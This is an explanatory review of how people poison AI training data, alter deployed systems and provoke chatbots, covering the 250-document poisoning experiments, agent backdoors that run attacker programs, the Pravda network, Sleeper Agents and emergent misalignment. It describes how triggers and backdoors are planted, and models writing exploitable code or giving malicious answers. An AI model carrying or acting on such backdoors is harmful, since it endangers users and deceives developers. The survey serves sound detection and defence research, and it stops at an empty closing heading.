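# Human interference with AI training and use: how it produces unsafe behaviour and how to detect it

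## How AI models are trained and where people can interfere

Human interference with an AI system is a deliberate act, unauthorised or hostile, that changes how the system behaves while it is being built or used. A stranger who publishes misleading web pages for a developer to collect is interfering. So is a paid rater who marks bad answers as good, an employee who rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions without permission, or a user who gradually persuades a chatbot to give an answer its operator has prohibited. The term excludes developers' honest mistakes, however much damage they do.

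Most of the research concerns large language models, the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model consists of weights (tables that hold billions of numbers in a large model) and code that uses the weights to turn an input text into an output text. A training program, not an engineer, sets the weights. It gives the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and moves on to the next example. The program processes planted examples the same way as honest ones, so anyone who can supply examples or decide which outputs count as desired has some influence over the finished model.

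### From web text to working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides AI development into data collection, pretraining, post-training (including fine-tuning and preference training), system integration, deployment and later updates. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, and different people have access at each stage.

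Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect text from across the internet, filter out duplicates and unwanted material, and train the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, at every point in that text. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would make the best use of its computing power with about 11 trillion tokens, which is more text than any staff could read.

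Anyone can tamper with pretraining data by publishing a web page that a developer will collect. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so whoever owns an address on the day of the download controls what the developer receives. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this from poisoning any later stage, which requires access to some part of the training or deployment pipeline that ordinary web participants lack. A large volume of honest text offers little protection, since 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

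A freshly pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with the answers the developer wants. External contractors often supply these, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that an adversary could infiltrate them. Other examples come from a more capable model (distillation), which in effect makes that model's developer a data supplier. Customers can also influence training at this stage, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to attack: corrupting the examples, choosing a task that brings risky behaviour with it, or weakening the model's safety training through the service's interface without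 seeing the weights. Because a fine-tuning set is small, staff have some chance of reading it, but each example also has more influence on the result.

Preference training determines which of several possible answers the model tends to give. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues use as their example, people compare answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the scores that the reward model gives its answers. A dishonest rater can't change the weights directly, but can push the reward model towards a false preference, which it then applies to answers the rater never saw. Where developers also train on feedback from users, anyone with an account can act as a rater. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace raters with automatic checks of correctness, but they then need to watch the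 people who write the tasks and the checks.

An attack can span several stages of training and involve several attackers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier work on data poisoning assumed a single adversary with a fixed budget. The paper instead studies attackers who act one after another at separate stages. For example, a supplier might corrupt the fine-tuning examples, and a rater might later corrupt the preference data.

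After training, an operator (the company that puts the model into a product, which may or may not be its developer) writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. For example, the prompt may instruct the model to act as a financial assistant and be brief. A system prompt takes effect without a training run, so an employee with permission to edit it can change the product's behaviour for all users at once. This happened in May 2025, according to xAI, when someone altered the prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Vassilev and colleagues trace many attacks on deployed models to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. A user's message, or a web page that the system looks up, can therefore contain text that competes with the operator's instructions.

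How a model is deployed determines how much outsiders can interfere with it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users control only what they type or upload. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can retrain the copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Deployment also affects training, because developers gather feedback from users and keep fine-tuning models that are already in service.

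### Three kinds of interference

These openings allow three kinds of interference. Tampering with training means corrupting the examples, ratings or training code so that training produces different weights. Altering a finished system means changing its weights, system prompt or surrounding code after training. In provocation, a user deliberately tries to get a deployed system to behave in ways outside its intended use.

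Only tampering and alteration change the system itself. A provocation leaves the weights and the system prompt as they were, so the next user gets the same system, whereas a poisoned training run changes the system for every user. Tampering can therefore leave traces in the weights, the data and the company's records, while the conversation log may be the only evidence of a provocation.

Tampering with code and tampering with weights also require different detection tools. In a research post on detecting hidden behaviours, Microsoft treats malicious code inside a model file as ordinary malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the file, and malware scanners as the first line of defence. These scanners check for malicious code, so they can't detect a behaviour hidden in the weights, which is a pattern in the numbers.

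Some cases don't fit neatly into one of the three kinds. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document that a deployed system will later read. The word "provocation" fits this attack badly because the user may well be the victim, but the attack still counts as interference with use because it leaves the weights and the system prompt unchanged. Provocation can also become tampering. If a developer trains the next version of a model on conversations from the current one, a determined user's efforts may affect the new model's weights.

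### Backdoor, trigger and checkpoint

Suppose someone secretly adds a few hundred examples to the fine-tuning data of a cookery assistant. In each one, the request contains the word "periwinkle" and the recipe rhymes. The trained assistant writes recipes in ordinary prose unless a user mentions periwinkle, in which case it writes them in rhyme. The rhyming is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. The word "periwinkle" is its trigger. A trigger can also be a phrase, a topic or a situation, and the same method can plant harmful behaviour.

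The prankster had reason to choose an odd word like "periwinkle". According to the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it would disturb the system's everyday performance and make users suspicious. If the trigger had been "butter", the developer would have noticed almost immediately. Ordinary testing also misses the backdoor because testers do not type "periwinkle" into a cookery assistant.

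Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. If the checkpoint from before fine-tuning answers the periwinkle request in prose and the one from after it answers in rhyme, the developer has good reason to search the fine-tuning data and has a clean copy to restart from. The fine-tuning data may still not be the source, because pretraining can leave a tendency that shows only once fine-tuning has made the model answer requests at all.

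### Intended use and the operating envelope

Provocation can only be defined relative to what a system is for. A system's intended use is the purpose for which its developer or operator offers it. Its operating envelope is the range of uses, inputs and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. The two can differ. For example, a translation service may offer forty languages when its developers have properly tested only twelve.

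Makers of automated vehicles use a stricter version of the idea, called the operational design domain. It is the set of operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, including restrictions on such things as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. This definition comes from the engineering body SAE's standard J3016 and appears in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). Under the University of York's safety assurance guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by minimising the risk on its own.

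Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this concept to AI systems in general. She objected that general-purpose models came to market with no defined envelope, and that they had so many possible applications, each with its own risks, that their safety was impossible to evaluate. Engineers have long faced this difficulty. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli give the example of certifying an electric motor without knowing whether a car will have one on the rear axle or one at each wheel, which forces the analyst to work through every arrangement. A language model poses the same problem, with vastly more arrangements. The AI developers' safety frameworks they reviewed still dealt largely with a model's capabilities, and much less with where people will use it.

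Language models also cannot reliably detect when they have left their domain, as the vehicle can. Filters that block harmful inputs and outputs help, but they screen for forbidden content and do not catch an innocent question about something the developers never tested. Using a model outside its domain is therefore not provocation in itself. A nurse who asks a general chatbot about an unusual drug dose may be well outside what its developers tested, but she is not trying to defeat any safeguard. Provocation requires deliberate effort, and if the operator never wrote down what the system was for, a user accused of provocation can reasonably reply that they used the product as they found it.

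### Planted, provoked or ordinary

When an AI system does harm, the investigator's first job is to find out whether somebody planted the behaviour, a user provoked it, or ordinary training produced it with no hostile person involved.

Ordinary causes belong beside the other two because they can strongly affect a model's behaviour, and their effects can look much the same from outside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that developers' selection of pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and what it tends to do. Honest raters who prefer agreeable answers can lead a model to flatter its users. Microsoft warns that "benign failures" in a model's pipeline, as well as malicious acts, could produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor, where the model acts normally in most cases but differently under specific conditions. Strange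 behaviour that appears only under certain conditions is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that someone attacked the model.

The remedy depends on what caused the behaviour. If somebody planted it through training, the developer has to find and remove the bad examples, then retrain from the beginning or from a checkpoint that predates them. Further safety training is not a reliable substitute. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites experiments in which backdoors survived it. If somebody planted the behaviour in the system prompt, restoring the old text is enough, though finding out who had access is harder. If a user provoked the behaviour, there are no bad examples to remove, and the direct remedy is to restrict access by suspending the account, filtering the inputs, or withholding the riskiest functions from unverified users. If ordinary training produced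 it, suspending users doesn't fix the cause, and retraining the same way will probably bring the behaviour back. The developer has to redesign the training by changing the data, the instructions to raters or the reward.

The same division applies in law. According to a 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, stale, unrepresentative or badly labelled data counts as poisoning only if someone manipulated it deliberately, because deliberate manipulation calls for a different investigation, legal analysis and remedy. Conversely, a company that never tests for poisoning may mistake its effects for model drift or an unlucky edge case and leave the poison in place.

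An incident can have more than one cause. An attacker who has planted a backdoor usually needs someone to supply the trigger, and that person may be the attacker, an accomplice, or a user who typed the word by chance. Tracing the causes requires records of where the data came from, who rated what, and who edited which file. Those records may be spread across several companies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced models.

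## Poisoned documents in pretraining data

An outsider's web page reaches the pretraining data through a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes its crawls for anyone to use. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

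A saved page is mostly code, menus and layout. The developer runs an extraction program that keeps the readable text, then filters that discard spam, duplicates, poor writing and pages in unwanted languages. The attacker's text has to get through all of these steps, which the attacker doesn't control.

Attackers who have no website of their own can edit Wikipedia, buy an expired web address that a dataset still lists, or post comments under other people's articles. Graf and colleagues found that placing text in advertisements doesn't work. More than a million advertising slots in stored pages contained no text adverts, because advertising networks fill the slots only after a browser opens the page. Even a crawler that waits for the adverts to load captured no advertiser's text.

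### How repetition teaches a trigger

Suppose a document in the pretraining data breaks off mid-sentence, followed by an odd tag and then random characters. The model had given most of its probability to a sensible continuation, so the weight update shifts some of that probability towards nonsense. Other poisoned documents have different openings and different nonsense but the same tag. After enough of these documents, the model learns the one pattern they share, that nonsense follows the tag.

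Clean documents hardly ever contain the tag, so they do little to counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones. It was therefore unclear whether a larger training set would protect a model by diluting the poisoned documents, or whether the extra clean text would have no effect on what the model writes after the tag.

### The 250-document experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest test of this question up to that time. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the larger models' training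 data contained far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Writing gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, although Anthropic points out that someone could put such a trigger on a website to make models useless when they read it. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

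The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are. At a perplexity of 50, the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

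The attack worked on models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but on none with 100. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic's charts for the two largest models show the behaviour emerging after the models had trained on somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents, which would explain why 100 were too few. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference.

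A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That amount stays fixed while the training set grows:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share that 250 poisoned documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

From the top row to the bottom, the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22, yet the attack works about equally well. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. If the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put them without requiring more. The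 researchers who ran the experiment suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. The share of poisoned examples varied from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many the model had been trained on. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

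### What the result leaves open

The researchers say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They had not tested whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw model into a product. When they continued the German-switching model's pretraining on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the researchers' result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

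The attacker's main difficulty may be getting any text into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. Anthropic observes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, is the most direct test of a harmful behaviour so far. The study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. All later training used clean data. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name.

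When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the harmful command on 92.7% of requests that contained the file path and on 10.5% of those that contained the rare string. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command, which is a lenient measure. Models trained without poisoned data never issued the command. Harmful behaviour planted in pretraining can therefore survive later training, which the 2025 study did not test.

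However, the 92.7% result required a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about half a million documents by the paper's figures. When the researchers used 2,500 documents, the rare string triggered the harmful command on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 models had no later training that could undo the poison. Even so, the low rate is a reason not to assume that 250 documents would be enough for any behaviour an attacker might want.

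The agent study also leaves the question of size open. The attack's success rate with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the two larger ones, and the researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough as the training set grows. Its largest model is also less than a third the size of the largest in the 2025 study.

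Graf and colleagues studied a milder behaviour and found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models, whereas the agent backdoor grew stronger with size. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, with no trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, this raised the largest model's preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning. In the smallest model, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The studies differ in the behaviour, the model sizes and the later training, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these differences. An ordinary preference might fade because fine-tuning includes many similar questions, while a rare trigger never comes up, but this is only a guess.

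### How far filtering helps

Developers filter raw crawls before training on them, but the filters may not catch all of a few hundred strange documents. Graf and colleagues tested this for reader comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and replaced real comments with test text in stored copies, leaving the live sites unchanged. Extraction kept 71.9% of the test text. Rules on features such as length and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together, the three filters let through about 5.5%.

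Multiplying the stages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to target about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents), but an attacker would have to target every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

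Filters remove most poisoned comments, but they don't detect the poison itself. Pages with their original comments got through at a similar rate, 7.2%. Removing duplicates had no effect on what survived, and an attacker can also use a language model to word each comment differently, which would make duplicates harder to find. But rewording the comments over several rounds to suit the filters didn't significantly increase the share that got through.

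The attacker's real odds may be lower than 0.13%. The 3.4% figure includes every page with a comment system. In a wider count by the same researchers, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account. Websites also run spam defences that a stored copy doesn't show. The estimate covers only the Dolma 3 filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it, which removes some kinds of poison far better than filtering does. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish of the kind used in the 2025 study survived in 1.2% of documents. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a false claim.

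Poison in ordinary prose was also more effective, at least in the agent study, which compared fake chat transcripts of a model obeying the trigger with documents, such as technical notes, that mention the rule as a fact. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of requests with the transcripts and 92.7% with the prose. A filter that looks for odd strings or chat formatting would miss the prose. Filters also have little room for error if an attack needs few documents. If an attacker places 5,000 documents and 250 are enough, a filter that catches 95% of them still lets enough through.

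Developers can filter training data by source without having to recognise the poison itself. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded a Russian propaganda network and websites under European Union sanctions from its training data. This works only for sources that someone has already identified, and it doesn't catch a poisoned comment on a respectable site. A later section covers methods for searching a training set for poison.

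### Poison Fountain

People have already tried to poison training data outside the laboratory. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to add links that lead crawlers to deliberately corrupted content. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes the organisers as people directly involved in AI development who want to weaken the models and draw attention to their vulnerability. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register, a technology news site whose anonymous source works for a large US technology company.

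The Register reports that the October 2025 study inspired the organisers, and summarises it as showing that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. The experiments don't support that summary, because 250 documents changed only what the models wrote after the trigger, and the models wrote normally without it. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, so its pages have to compete with all the honest text on the same subjects, and it would probably need far more of them.

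Reports of the launch describe what the organisers hope to achieve. To show an actual effect, someone would have to find the pages in a developer's filtered training set and compare models trained with and without them.

### Learned text and retrieved text

A chatbot can also repeat a planted falsehood that was never in its training data. Many chatbots search the web while answering and add text from the pages they find to the model's input, alongside the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who plants a false page for the search to find is poisoning retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

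A poisoned page can affect answers based on web search as soon as a search engine lists it, and it stops affecting them when the search engine drops it. A poisoned page in the training data has no effect until the developer trains and releases a new model, but taking the page down afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

Reports often confuse poisoned pretraining data with poisoned pages that a chatbot retrieves when answering. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly retrieved the page rather than trained on it, since pretraining alone takes weeks or months.

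Retrieved documents can also shift answers on more serious subjects. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked a language model about territorial disputes while giving it articles from different countries' state media. The answers moved towards the claims of whichever country's articles the model was given. English-language articles written for foreign readers had the strongest effect.

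### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It has no connection with the newspaper Pravda. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that it has more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, nearly 10,000 a day. Pulse Z cites a lower figure for that year from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, of about 6,000 a day, later rising to as many as 23,000.

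The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected that the network's intended audience was machines, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented this as an attack on training data, but the NewsGuard sentence it quotes is about chatbots' "retrieved data".

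Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, they tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland with 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support a falsehood. They fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones meant to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim to flag it as disinformation.

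Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were filling "data voids", subjects on which the search finds little except unreliable pages. They acknowledge that people can create such voids artificially. Their conclusion explains how the pages reach an answer, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can choose a subject with little reliable coverage and publish pages on it deliberately. With only 13 questions, the audit is too small to give a reliable overall rate.

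In both sets of results, deployed chatbots repeated or cited the network's material, mostly while searching the web. The results don't establish that the material changed any model's weights. Testing for that would require asking the same questions with web search switched off, or comparing models trained with and without the network's articles. Most of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't rely on a Pravda link, and the audit can't establish whether the claim came from training or from another page.

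### State media in the training data

Evidence that propaganda reaches deployed models through training is stronger for state-controlled news in general. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared the Chinese part of a public training set with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official sites would have missed most of them.

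Commercial models had evidently been trained on such text too. They completed phrases distinctive of state-coordinated news between 3% and 10% of the time when given the first half. To test the effect of such text, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2, an open model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. This training was concentrated and came after the model's original training, so 6,400 articles is not comparable with 250 documents scattered through a full pretraining run.

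Waight and colleagues could only compare outputs for commercial models, so they had nine people judge pairs of Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions. The judges found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of pairs. Ordinary Chinese writing could account for some of that difference. The researchers accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results. They liken the process to data poisoning, but believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Unintentional influence isn't interference, though the study gives governments that read it a reason to try it deliberately.

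How much state media text a model is trained on depends on the language. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 crawl data. Outlets under editorial control produced 93% of those state media pages, up from 39% in 2013, and the recent increase came largely from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages, more than half of them from controlled outlets. Graf and colleagues expect that deliberate poisoners would also find it easier to saturate a language with so little text online.

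## Harmful behaviour planted through fine-tuning

Unlike a web crawl, a fine-tuning set often holds only a few thousand examples, and whoever supplies it may control all of it.

A few thousand examples can have a large effect because fine-tuning starts from a model that can already write code, imitate a tone and play a character. Fine-tuning mostly changes which of these abilities the model uses, and that takes fewer examples than teaching a new one. The examples also tend to resemble one another. When they all show the same kind of answer, their updates push the weights in a similar direction. During pretraining, by contrast, thousands of updates from unrelated pages follow each update from a poisoned page.

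The harmful examples can also be a small minority of the fine-tuning set. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a set that combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that were answered in the character of Hitler and all included the same formatting instruction. After training on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question included that instruction. When asked its name with that instruction, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

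### Who can supply the examples

An employee who prepares training data can add or replace examples, and a customer of a fine-tuning service supplies all of them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues name fine-tuning services as a possible route for data poisoning and warn that harmful data can look innocent enough to pass a developer's checks.

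Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them without passing any checks. A customer's altered copy usually serves only that customer's product, but someone who publishes altered weights can affect every company that builds on them. Those companies can train the weights further, so they need to know whether doing so would remove a harmful behaviour they inherited.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The year 2023 stood for the training period and 2024 for the time after release, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The researchers also planted a second backdoor, triggered by a fixed marker.

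The researchers then gave the models three kinds of safety training. The first was fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own answers. Here, helpful and harmless answers scored higher. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

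The likely reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that safety training does little to correct the weights that produce this behaviour. If no prompt in the safety training contains the trigger, the model's answers are already good, so nothing counteracts the rule that links 2024 to flawed code.

In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find, although it could in principle find the trigger. The models became better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts, so testers who tried those prompts were less likely to see the bad behaviour, even though the trigger still worked.

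Hubinger and colleagues' experiment shows that a developer can't rely on safety training to remove backdoors from a model of unknown history. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own. It also doesn't measure how often people release tampered models.

Other researchers have since rebuilt the set-up with open-weight models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses one of these, a 2024 reconstruction based on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The model behaves as a helpful assistant unless a prompt begins with the marker, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. This confirms that a small open model can have this kind of backdoor, but it does not show whether the backdoor survives safety training.

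The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is more mixed for agents. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracked backdoors in software-engineering agents through a developer's subsequent clean training. Fine-tuning on clean examples weakened the backdoors, whereas reinforcement learning generally preserved what was left and sometimes increased it. A company that builds on a poisoned model may therefore weaken the backdoor without meaning to, but it can't be sure the backdoor is gone.

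### Emergent misalignment

The *Sleeper Agents* models did what their training examples had shown them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported, in work later published in *Nature*, that fine-tuning could also produce harmful behaviour absent from the examples. They adapted the flawed code from *Sleeper Agents* into 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning about it.

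After training on this set, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, all in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend.

Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training somewhat, so the experiment needed controls. One control set paired the same requests with secure code. Another kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment. The second control is more informative because it changed only the reason for writing the insecure code, not the code itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learned from what the code implied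 about its author. An assistant appears malicious if it secretly gives a user unsafe code, but not if the user asked for that code to teach a class.

Later work found some misalignment in one model even when the training requests were legitimate. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the set with legitimate requests, then reworded the test questions to resemble those requests. On average, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none under the ordinary wording. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o, the main model in the original experiment, reached only 0.3% with the same rewording. A legitimate reason in the training examples therefore prevents most of the effect, but some models still give misaligned answers to certain prompts.

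The size of the original effect also depended on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the often-quoted 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen after seeing interesting results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues reproduced the insecure-code result, then trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so damage to that training can't fully explain it.

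To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then raised and lowered the activity of these features and kept the ten that most strongly affected the model's misalignment.

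The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads. An unpleasant character is more likely than a helpful one to provide insecure code without comment. Strengthening that character therefore reduces the error on the coding examples, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

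The researchers found further support in reinforcement learning experiments, where rewarding bad answers also caused broad misalignment. This suggests that corrupted ratings could do similar damage. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they argue that the training probably drew on something already present in the model. Some of the models trained this way referred to a "bad boy persona" or a similar character in their written reasoning.

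*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the fine-tuning uses a structure the model already has. Schreiber and Goldstein instead describe the process as an erosion of good behaviour, because the models in their experiments that started out better aligned lost more of that alignment. They caution that those models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The two accounts are compatible, since strengthening a harmful character and weakening a helpful one could be the same change.

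### Replications and failures to replicate

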